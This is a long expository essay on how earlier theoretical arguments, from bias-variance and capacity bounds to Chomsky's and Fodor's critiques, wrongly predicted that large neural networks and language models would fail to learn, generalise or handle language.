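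In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows in the same way. Developers now train their strongest models to write long stretches of reasoning before they answer, so the limits on a single pass reveal little about what those models can do. The 2024 theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Hawkins knew in 1961 that suitable parameters existed for multilayer networks, but researchers then spent many years looking for a way to train them.

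## Statistical arguments that large networks would not learn or generalise

Training can fail to find suitable parameters, as it did for multilayer networks in the 1960s. It can also find parameters that fit every training example but perform poorly on new ones. Researchers call success on new examples generalisation, and by the early 1990s statisticians had a well-developed theory of it that gave reasons to avoid large networks. A network with more parameters than training examples can memorise every example, including any errors, so it seemed unlikely to learn much that would help with new ones.

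Developers have since built their most successful systems by making networks larger. The theorems behind the advice are still true, like those in *Perceptrons*, so the mistake was in how people applied them.

### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave the best-known version of the argument. Suppose that a learning method makes a prediction *f* for some new input, and that the best possible prediction is *g*. A different set of training examples would have led to a different *f*. The squared error, averaged over all the training sets the method might have received, splits exactly into two parts:

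mean of (*f* − *g*)² = ((mean of *f*) − *g*)² + mean of (*f* − (mean of *f*))²

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the method's average answer is from the right answer. The second is the variance, which measures how much its answer changes with the particular examples it is trained on.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A rigid method predicts 7, 8 and 9 after training on three different sets of examples. Its average prediction is 8, so its squared bias is 4, its variance is about 0.7 and its total error is about 4.7. A flexible method predicts 6, 10 and 14. Its average is 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is about 10.7, which makes its total error higher than the rigid method's.

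Geman and colleagues expected small networks to behave like the rigid method and large ones like the flexible method. They tested this on 1,200 handwritten digits, made harder to read by flipping each pixel between black and white with a probability of 20 per cent. They trained networks of different sizes on many sets of 200 digits. As they added hidden units, bias mostly fell and variance mostly rose.

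In "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat concluded that learning complex tasks is "essentially impossible" unless designers build carefully chosen biases into the machine. One such bias would be the expectation that a digit stays the same digit when it moves across the page. Without such expectations, a network would need examples of almost everything. For a task like reading any legible handwriting, they wrote, a large enough training set "exists only in theory".

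The formula is an identity, so no experiment could refute it. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that a network able to represent almost any pattern is about equally likely to learn any of them. If so, variance should keep growing with network size, and only an impossible amount of data could bring it down.

### A bound that allows 1,900 per cent error

Statistical learning theory seemed to turn the advice into a theorem. Its central idea is capacity, which measures how flexibly a set of possible models can fit arbitrary data. In the simplest case the set contains a finite number of models, *H*, and the learner picks one after seeing *n* independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model in the set satisfies:

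true error ≤ training error + √((ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

In words, a model's error rate on new examples is unlikely to be much higher than its training error rate if there were few models to choose from and many training examples. With 1,000 possible models, 10,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the added term is about 0.02, so a model that made no mistakes in training will almost certainly be wrong on no more than about 2 per cent of new cases.

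The same formula gives a very different result for an image-recognition network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on 50,000 images for *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). The network had 1,649,402 parameters. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the network has 2 to the power 52.8 million possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million. Dividing by twice the number of images gives 366, and the square root of 366 is about 19. The bound therefore allows an error rate of up to 1,900 per cent, so it would hold even if the network got every new image wrong. Bringing the added term below 1 would take more than 18 million training images. The actual network got about 14 per cent of new images wrong.

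The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible source of examples and for every model in the set, including one that fits the training data by luck. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that low capacity is necessary to guarantee good generalisation in all circumstances, but a model can generalise well without it. The lack of a guarantee therefore does not imply that a large network will generalise badly.

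Statisticians nevertheless often took the lack of a guarantee that large networks would generalise as a prediction that they would not. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". This matched what statisticians had seen in small models, but the theorem does not show what typically happens.

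Counting parameters can also understate a model's capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the family of curves sin(*αx*), which has only one adjustable number, *α*, but infinite capacity. A large enough *α* makes the curve wiggle fast enough to separate arbitrarily large sets of points in any way.

### Local minima and the no-free-lunch theorem

Some researchers also feared that training would get stuck. Backpropagation adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its error, so it can stop at a local minimum, where no small step helps even though a much lower error is possible elsewhere. Geman and colleagues mentioned the problem of finding good minima only in passing, but other researchers took it very seriously. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether even a three-unit threshold network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so probably no fast method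 always works. Support vector machines, a rival method with a tidier theory, have no poor local minima. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, many researchers had moved on to them by 2008, and neural networks seemed a backwater.

Blum and Rivest's result is also about the worst case. It implies that some sets of examples are very hard to fit, but not that sets of photographs or sentences are among them.

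People still misuse the no-free-lunch theorem in a similar way. The version for learning concerns a method's average success over every possible pattern. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of six. There are four ways to label the other two, and if all four are equally likely, any method gets one of the two right on average, the same as tossing a coin.

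The theorem does not rule out a general-purpose learning method that does well across many real tasks. Its average gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings of a large set of inputs are patternless noise that nobody needs a machine to learn. Guerzhoy found the same gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the theorem shows every learning method must favour some patterns over others and will do badly somewhere, but they consider it "too quick" to infer that nothing general can be said about successful learning.

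### Networks that can memorise noise

Large networks succeeded before researchers could explain why. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual contest based on ImageNet photographs. Its top five guesses included the right label for 85 per cent of the images, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner, a support vector machine. Yann LeCun, who built the networks that read bank cheques, had described a similar design with 60,000 parameters in 1998. AlexNet had 60 million, or more than 40 for each image in the contest's collection.

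Geman and colleagues were right that such networks need a great deal of data, but they did not expect anyone to collect enough. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, told an interviewer that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

One could still defend the older theory by supposing that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of what a large network could represent. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, and gave each of the 50,000 training images a random label. There was then nothing to learn, so a network whose effective capacity was small should have failed to fit the labels. They changed nothing else about the training. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly, without any of the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation:

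| Network | Parameters | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

Every network memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better on new images than guessing, which scores 10 per cent. The same networks generalised when trained on the real labels, so their capacity cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also assigned random labels to more than a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and a larger network fitted 95 per cent of those labels.

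Training did not get stuck either. With the same settings, the networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than real ones. Local minima were evidently not much of an obstacle for networks of this size, even on data with no pattern to guide the search.

The table also supports Geman and colleagues' claim that designed biases help. The plain network has slightly more parameters than Inception and fits the training images equally well, but it does far worse on new ones. Inception's design is based on the assumption that a useful detail, such as an edge or an eye, can appear anywhere in a picture. This design made good solutions more likely when the data had a pattern, but it did not rule out bad ones, since Inception could still memorise noise.

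Designers may not have to supply the bias. Vision transformers have no built-in rule that an object is the same object wherever it appears. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites evidence that, after training, they can respond to shifted images more consistently than networks designed with that rule.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues measured how a model's error on new data changed as they varied its size. In one experiment they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The first layer was random and fixed, so training adjusted only the second. They increased the number of units from far below 10,000 to far above it.

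At first, error on new digits followed the textbook pattern, falling as the model grew and then rising as it began to fit accidents of the training data. It peaked at 10,000 units, just enough to fit every training image exactly, where the model was useless as a classifier. A cautious statistician would have stopped adding units well before this point. But as Belkin and colleagues kept adding them, the error fell again, eventually below its lowest value before the peak. They called this curve double descent. They also found it in an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes. The error in that network peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

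Their explanation starts from the number of ways a model can fit the data exactly. At the peak there is essentially only one, and the model must bend sharply to pass through every point. Beyond the peak there are infinitely many, and their method picks the one with the smallest norm, which roughly means the smallest parameters overall. A larger model has more small-norm solutions. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the norm was about 695 with 40 units and about 159 with 4,000 units, and the larger model's curve was visibly smoother.

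The variance of a flexible model need not keep growing with its size. Geman and colleagues may have seen a hint of this. In their experiment, variance dipped in the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units and more than 6,000 parameters for 200 training digits. They suspected that complications in training caused the dip, and they may be right, since they had stopped training each network early. Physicists had already described the second descent in simple models, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work from as early as 1989. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) adds that researchers have to measure variance directly, because total error can fall while variance rises if bias falls faster.

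Belkin and colleagues also found that their small networks were harder to train than their large ones. Results below the peak depended heavily on the random starting point, so they started each network there from the parameters of a smaller, already trained one. Above the peak, ordinary random starts were usually enough. One plausible reason is that a network with more parameters than it needs has so many good solutions that there is nearly always one downhill from wherever it starts. Adding parameters therefore made local minima less of a problem, the opposite of what had been feared.

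Double descent does not explain everything about large networks. Developers often train language models on many more words than the models have parameters, and mostly use each text only once, so these models never fit all their data exactly.

### What newer theory explains

Wilson argues that none of this required a new theory, because a bound statisticians have known for decades already covers it. The bound above treats all *H* models alike. A more general version lets the analyst give each model *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before seeing the data, with the weights adding to at most 1, and replaces ln *H* with ln(1/*P*(*h*)). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that equal weights give back the textbook bound. The analyst can instead give more weight to models that a short computer file can describe. The bound then depends on how far one can compress the network that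 training found, rather than on the number of models in the set.

If the image network with 52.8 million bits of parameters could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the added term would fall from 19 to about 0.26. Wilson reports that sharper bounds of this family guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed like this, so the bound also distinguishes Zhang and colleagues' networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones.

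Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a similar bound for language models with about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). They measured a model's loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Blind guessing has a loss of about 11 on their scale, and a trained model about 2. In a typical case, their bound guarantees that a compressed copy of the model will have a loss of at most about 3.8 on new text. Across a family of real models, the bound became tighter as the models grew, the opposite of what the older bound would suggest.

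These results explain why a large network *can* generalise, but they explain less about why training finds compressible solutions. Small norm is only part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues halved the error of one digit classifier by processing the images first, yet its norm rose from about 220 to 390. Wilson suggests that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible parameter settings than bad ones. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until some fitted the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

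Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that appeals to simplicity can fully explain why large networks generalise. Whether a model is simple depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that makes simple models more accurate for all data. The newer bounds are tight only when a compressible model fits the data, which is true of photographs and text but not mathematically guaranteed. Finzi and colleagues also leave open why the loss falls so regularly with scale. Their bound covers only next-token prediction, not the quality of long answers generated by the model.

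### A thousand words without a mistake

In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that long answers were exactly where language models must fail. It was one part of his wider case against them. Language models write one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct at the end is then

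(1 − *e*)ⁿ

and this shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, it is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. Only one answer in about 23,000 would be right. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three assumptions about errors:

- *They are equally likely at every token.* Most tokens in an answer are easy, such as the end of a common phrase. If only 20 of the 1,000 carry a 1 per cent risk and the rest carry none, the answer is right 82 per cent of the time.
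- *They are independent.* In practice they probably cluster in questions that the model finds hard. Suppose that it never errs on nine questions out of ten and errs on 10 per cent of tokens in the tenth. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 90 per cent of the answers are right.
- *They are irreversible.* One wrong token ruins the answer, whatever the model writes afterwards.

The third assumption matters most. Suppose instead that once an answer has gone wrong, each further token has a probability *r* of correcting it, because the model notices a contradiction or a program it has written fails to run. As the answer gets longer, the probability that it is correct at any given token approaches *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, this limit is 91 per cent. If *r* equals *e*, it is 50 per cent. The probability falls towards zero, as in LeCun's formula, only if *r* is zero.

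His formula therefore gives the worst case for a given error rate, in which no error is corrected, but he used it to predict how models would ordinarily behave. Statisticians had made the same mistake with the capacity bound when they took the largest error it allowed as a guide to the error they would see.

The prediction has failed. Writing out reasoning before answering has made models much better, whereas LeCun's assumptions imply that it would make them less reliable. Models often catch and correct their mistakes as they reason. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, code and commands, LeCun's formula requires fewer than one error per 140,000 tokens for even a 50 per cent chance of success. Models make mistakes far more often than that, but they also run tests, read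 the error messages and try again.

LeCun was right that length adds difficulty. Models still fail more often on longer tasks, and some errors are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message to the wrong person. His formula is a fair warning about those steps. But how long a task a model can finish depends on how often it detects and corrects its mistakes, which the formula doesn't include.

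## Claims that language and reasoning need built-in rules

LeCun believed in learning machines long before language models existed. As an engineering student in Paris in the 1980s, he read a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that people are born with a capacity for language, and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought they learn most of it. LeCun decided Chomsky must be wrong because "we learn everything", according to an interview quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026).

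Chomsky and several philosophers and psychologists held that human language and thought depend on partly innate structures, so a neural network that starts without them will lack something essential. This theory is about people, and it supports predictions about machines only if one also assumes that a machine must acquire language as a child does, or from as little evidence.

### Questions that children rarely hear

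Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from mistakes that children don't make. English speakers turn "The girl will win" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A child could infer from this that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The girl who can swim will win". Moving the main clause's auxiliary correctly gives "Will the girl who can swim win?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the girl who swim will win?" Children reliably avoid this mistake by about age five, although they rarely hear a sentence that would show which rule is right.

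Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. What children hear is compatible with many rules, and adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong.
2. Children nevertheless settle on the right rule.
3. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning method could pick out that rule.
4. So children must have innate expectations that are specific to language.

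Opponents reject the conclusion because they think general learning mechanisms can find the rule from indirect evidence, such as how clauses behave in other kinds of sentences. The argument also doesn't cover machines, which can read far more than any child hears. A forecast about machines requires the further assumption that no amount of text would be enough to learn the rule.

### What Gold proved

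In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem that seemed to give the argument mathematical support. Gold imagined a learner who hears sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each one. Every sentence of the language eventually appears, in any order and with any number of repetitions, but the learner is never told which strings of words are not sentences. To succeed on a class of languages, the learner must eventually reach a correct grammar and keep it, for every language in the class and every order of presentation.

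Gold proved that no learner can do this if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, as the standard mathematical classes of grammar all do. A toy class whose only word is "ha" shows why. In language 1 the only sentence is "ha", in language 2 the sentences are "ha" and "ha ha", and so on. In one further language, a sentence can be any number of "ha"s.

1. A teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1. A learner who always succeeds must guess this eventually, because language 1 may be the right answer.
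2. The teacher then adds "ha ha", and repeats it until the learner guesses language 2.
3. The teacher continues in this way for ever. Every possible sentence turns up, so the learner is in fact hearing the infinite language, but the learner has changed the guess infinitely often and so has failed.

Gold's proof depends on a teacher who can hold back a sentence for as long as it takes to mislead the learner, which real speakers don't do. Suppose instead that sentences arrive at random and that "ha ha ha" would be 1 per cent of them if the language were the infinite one. A learner who hears 1,000 sentences without it then has strong evidence that it is not a sentence. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner who uses probabilities in this way can learn context-free grammars, a class to which Gold's result applies, from correct sentences alone. Horning's method was far too slow to use, but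 his proof showed that Gold's theorem does not rule out statistical learning. A language model also has an easier task than Gold's learner, since it only has to predict text well, without having to settle on an exactly correct grammar.

Gold's theorem does not show that children have innate grammar. Gold suggested several ways children could learn a language despite the theorem, including that they receive corrections nobody has noticed, or that there are limits on the order in which they hear sentences. Another is that the class of possible human languages is small, but a general limit on memory or attention could make it small.

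### Grammar from ten million words

Yang and colleagues tested the argument more directly. They trained small transformers on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what children hear by the age of five, most of it transcribed speech. They removed the sentences that directly show the right rule for questions and for three other patterns:

- *Islands.* "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is English, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
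- *Binding.* In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word cannot be "himself".
- *Wanna.* "Who do you want to laugh?" cannot become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The researchers then gave each network pairs of sentences and counted how often it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column of the table shows GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

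| Pattern | 10 million words | 50 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 95.1% |
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 77.5% |
| Wanna | 77.7% | 84.9% | 43.6% |

The small networks beat chance on every pattern without built-in grammar or direct examples. But they barely beat it on questions, and training on five times as much text did not help. GPT-2's low score on "wanna" probably reflects how rarely people write the word. GPT-5.4, a much larger recent model, scored above 90 per cent on all nine subtypes of these patterns.

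A general-purpose learner can therefore acquire these rules from enough text. GPT-5.4 is imperfect evidence for this because its training text presumably included linguistics papers that list such sentences and mark the bad ones, whereas young children learn without reading such papers. GPT-2's results are harder to explain this way. The training objective also matters. In 2018, recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward, learned the wrong rule when researchers trained them to turn statements into questions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reports that later researchers got the right rule from the same examples by using an objective closer to ordinary text prediction.

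Direct evidence may also be more common than the percentages suggest. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the sentences adults say to children settle the rule for questions, according to an earlier estimate, but Yang and colleagues found 0.22 per cent in their own collection. At that rate, and at five words a sentence, ten million words would contain about 4,400 such sentences.

### John loves the girl

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader argument, about thought in general. Nobody, they observed, can understand "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but native speakers are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued from it against neural networks as theories of the mind:

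1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, arranged by the same rules, as sentences do.
3. The units of a neural network are linked only by connections of various strengths. Nothing about such a network guarantees that if it can represent one of these thoughts, it can represent the other.
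4. Somebody could wire up a network so that it manipulates structured symbols. But then the symbols would explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware they run on.

*Systematicity redux* describes the result as a dilemma in which networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the theory they were meant to replace.

Defenders of networks, known as connectionists, disputed the premises of the argument. Some denied that people are as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, and others denied that networks lack structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous existing attempts to represent structure in networks. Paul Smolensky worked out one of the clearest methods. In it, one list of numbers stands for John and another for the role of lover. Multiplying every number in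 one list by every number in the other gives a pattern for John as lover. Adding a similar pattern for the girl as the one who is loved gives a pattern for the thought that John loves the girl. Swapping the roles gives a different pattern built from the same lists, and a network can recover who loves whom from either pattern.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that showing a network *can* be systematic was not enough, because a theory of the mind had to explain why people cannot fail to be systematic. Symbolic theories don't obviously meet this standard either, since a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". By 1994 researchers had proposed many models as answers to the challenge, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) said it was generally unclear whether the models met it.

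Fodor and Pylyshyn were explaining how minds work and set no limit on what machines could do. But their argument suggests that a network with no built-in symbols will not reliably apply what it has learned to new combinations, which is a testable claim.

### Learning to jump twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested this experimentally. It introduced SCAN, a small language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which translates into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by JUMP. A person who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean also knows what "jump twice" means. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks of 180 designs on part of the language and tested them on the rest.

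| What the networks had to do | Best score |
|---|---|
| Follow new commands chosen at random | 99.8% |
| Produce 24 to 48 actions after training on 22 at most | 20.8% |
| Combine "turn left" with other words after seeing the command only alone | 90.3% |
| Combine "jump" with other words after seeing it only alone | 1.2% |

The networks did well on "turn left" because many other commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left. They had no such help with "jump". One network correctly followed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

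*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) described these failures as what Fodor and the psychologist Gary Marcus had conjectured. This was fair, since both had expected networks to generalise by similarity instead of by rule. But the "jump" test is peculiar, because seeing the word only on its own gives a network little evidence that it behaves like "run". Lake and Baroni conceded that the test was arguably too opaque. When they added 32 commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best network's score on new combinations rose to 88.4 per cent. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) also found that SCAN did not always measure the kind of generalisation it was designed for.

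Six years later the same two researchers largely overcame the failure in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar, a few worked examples and a new instruction to carry out. The meanings of words changed from puzzle to puzzle, so instead of memorising them the network had to learn to work out a word's meaning from the examples and combine it with others. They then froze the network's parameters and compared it with 25 people, who saw 14 examples in an invented language and answered 10 questions.

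The people gave the answer the rules required 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. On answers longer than any in the examples, the people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as the people, though partly because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training. With a variant of this training, transformers made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of SCAN's "jump" commands. They still failed when SCAN required longer sequences than those in their training.

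In 2022 researchers at Google showed that a language model could handle the longer sequences too. They gave one of OpenAI's models 14 worked examples of how to break a SCAN command into parts, and it got at least 99 per cent right on every version of the test. The model's training text included the word "jump", so invented words make a fairer test. One group of critics asked models to suppose that "glart" means both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, and to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are linguists, were not sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had in mind and noted that the answer could change if "glart" took its subject and object in a different order from "please". Models now do something similar whenever a programmer invents a name for a function and asks them to use it in new code.

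The claim about performance has therefore failed, but the dilemma about explanation remains. A follower of Fodor can say that Lake and Baroni's training made a network implement symbols. A connectionist can answer that nobody built the symbols in, and that people don't look much like symbol systems either, since they follow the rules only four times in five.

### What ChatGPT was supposed to get wrong

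Chomsky applied his theory to language models in a newspaper essay in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) argued that such programs only describe and predict, whereas intelligence involves explaining. In the essay's example, a program might predict that an apple will fall, but thinking means being able to say that it would not have fallen "but for the force of gravity". They wrote that the programs' "deepest flaw" was being unable to say what is not the case and what could not be the case.

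They also gave the example of "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can usefully talk to John. They wrote that a program might well take it to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. They added that correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data".

The essay prints a long conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, but includes no ChatGPT responses about the apple or the sentence about John. Current language models interpret the sentence correctly, can explain how it differs from "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", and can say what an apple would do without gravity. An AI system's proof that something cannot exist is also a precise statement of what could not be the case. These predictions were wrong. The essay's claim that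 such systems' predictions will "always be superficial and dubious" was also wrong, unless "superficial" means only that the system lacks human understanding, in which case no performance could refute the claim.

The conversation about Mars is also weak evidence, because developers can train the same network to give opinions more or less freely. ChatGPT may have declined to give an opinion because of that training, rather than because of what the essay called "the moral indifference born of unintelligence".

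### Languages that nobody could learn

In the essay, Chomsky and his co-authors also claimed that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", which cannot be tested by talking to a chatbot. A humanly impossible language breaks the rules that innate grammar is supposed to impose, for example by placing a word of negation after the third word of every sentence. If models learn such a language as easily as English, they do not share the biases that Chomsky attributes to children.

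The essay linked to a single experiment, a 2020 study of recurrent networks by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim on transformers. They altered a collection of English text in various ways, trained new copies of GPT-2 on each version, and tracked perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Their languages were of three main kinds:

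- *Shuffled.* The words of each sentence come in a scrambled order. The order is random in one version, fixed for each sentence length in others, and scrambled only within short stretches in others again.
- *Reversed.* All or part of each sentence runs backwards.
- *Counting.* The ending that marks a verb as singular or plural appears four words or tokens after the verb, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes something like "He clean his very messy bookshelf s".

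English had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. The gap was large for the fully shuffled languages, smaller for the reversed ones and tiny for those with counting rules. However, a closer test showed that the models predicted the displaced verb endings less well than normal ones.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. A randomly shuffled language is harder for any learner, because nobody can predict a random order. A language with a different scrambled order for each sentence length is in effect many languages at once. They argue that the important evidence comes from the other impossible languages, several of which the models learned almost as easily as English.

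Reversal is a cleaner test than random shuffling. A sentence contains the same amount of information in either direction, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on English and on English backwards. Any consistent difference must come from the way the model learns. Experiments disagree about whether such a difference exists. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The model learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Full reversal was no harder to learn than the original in seven of the nine languages. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that reversed English was much harder than ordinary English for GPT-2, but only slightly harder for a type of recurrent network. They ran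 each condition only once, so this is weak evidence, but it may help explain why Mitchell and Bowers found so little difference in 2020.

Technical choices probably account for some of the conflict. Ziv and colleagues used text from Wikipedia, divided it into words differently and omitted a warm-up phase from training. They accept that such choices could change the results, but argue that if the method can tell possible languages from impossible ones, it should not be that fragile. Perplexity is also a crude measure. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared "a glass of cold water" with the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold" and the grammatical but absurd "a glass of cold laptops". Across eight models, absurd sentences were more surprising than ungrammatical ones. The paper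 also relays an objection by the linguist Tim Hunter that the counting experiment changed two things at once. The experiment compared an ending next to its verb with one several words away, so the distance rather than the counting might have caused the difficulty.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as an answer. Bowers and Mitchell argue that a model is not like a person if it easily learns even one impossible language. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, treat successes and failures as equally useful clues to a model's biases. Researchers have no agreed list of impossible languages, and it is also uncertain how people learn and process them. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately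 as real Italian, but Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain processes the two differently.

The claim of equal facility is false as an absolute statement, since GPT-2 finds some learnable but badly scrambled languages much harder than English. It is close to true of GPT-2 for the languages linguists care about most, such as those with counting rules, but these experiments did not test the much larger models in use today. The claim was never a good reason to expect poor performance, because being able to learn languages no child could learn does not necessarily make a machine worse at English.

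### The child's head start

The remaining dispute is mostly about how children learn language from so few words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of five, while developers train most language models on billions or more. The abilities of large models do not refute Chomsky's claim that children bring something to the task, because none of these models learned under a child's conditions. Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap by training networks on 10 million words with three kinds of help: practice on an artificial language with nested structure, explicit information about sentence structure, and a memory that was short at first and then grew. Each has been proposed as something children might have. These additions improved the networks' grammar in general, but did not consistently help with the four patterns that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about.

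Futrell and Mahowald accept that learners need biases, perhaps including innate ones. They think language models have shown only that these biases can be soft preferences rather than strict grammatical rules, and that many of them can be useful for things other than language. One example is a preference for connections between nearby words. Bowers and Mitchell think such preferences are not enough, because the models need so much data.

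A recent experiment suggests how general a useful head start could be. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on artificial sequences that shared some statistical properties with language but contained no real language. When given ordinary text as input, the transformer began to predict it without further training. Like children in Chomsky's account, it had expectations about what languages are like before it was given any, but it had learned them from examples.

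## Forecasts that progress would wait for missing conceptual breakthroughs

Unlike Chomsky, who thought he knew what learning machines lacked, other forecasters have predicted only that AI needs ideas nobody has had yet. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had named the field, said that future work would require conceptual breakthroughs. He said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins" and three-tenths of a Manhattan Project, that the Einsteins had to come first, and that he thought this would take five to 500 years. According to a report cited by Muehlhauser, McCarthy had been more hopeful in 1963, when he founded Stanford's AI project to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres dates the Einstein remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.

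McCarthy's forecast runs to 2477, so no one can call it too optimistic yet. The part about money is easier to check. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, very roughly $35 billion today, and AI companies have spent many times three-tenths of that. Whether the Einsteins came before the money depends on whether the inventors of backpropagation and the transformer count as Einsteins.

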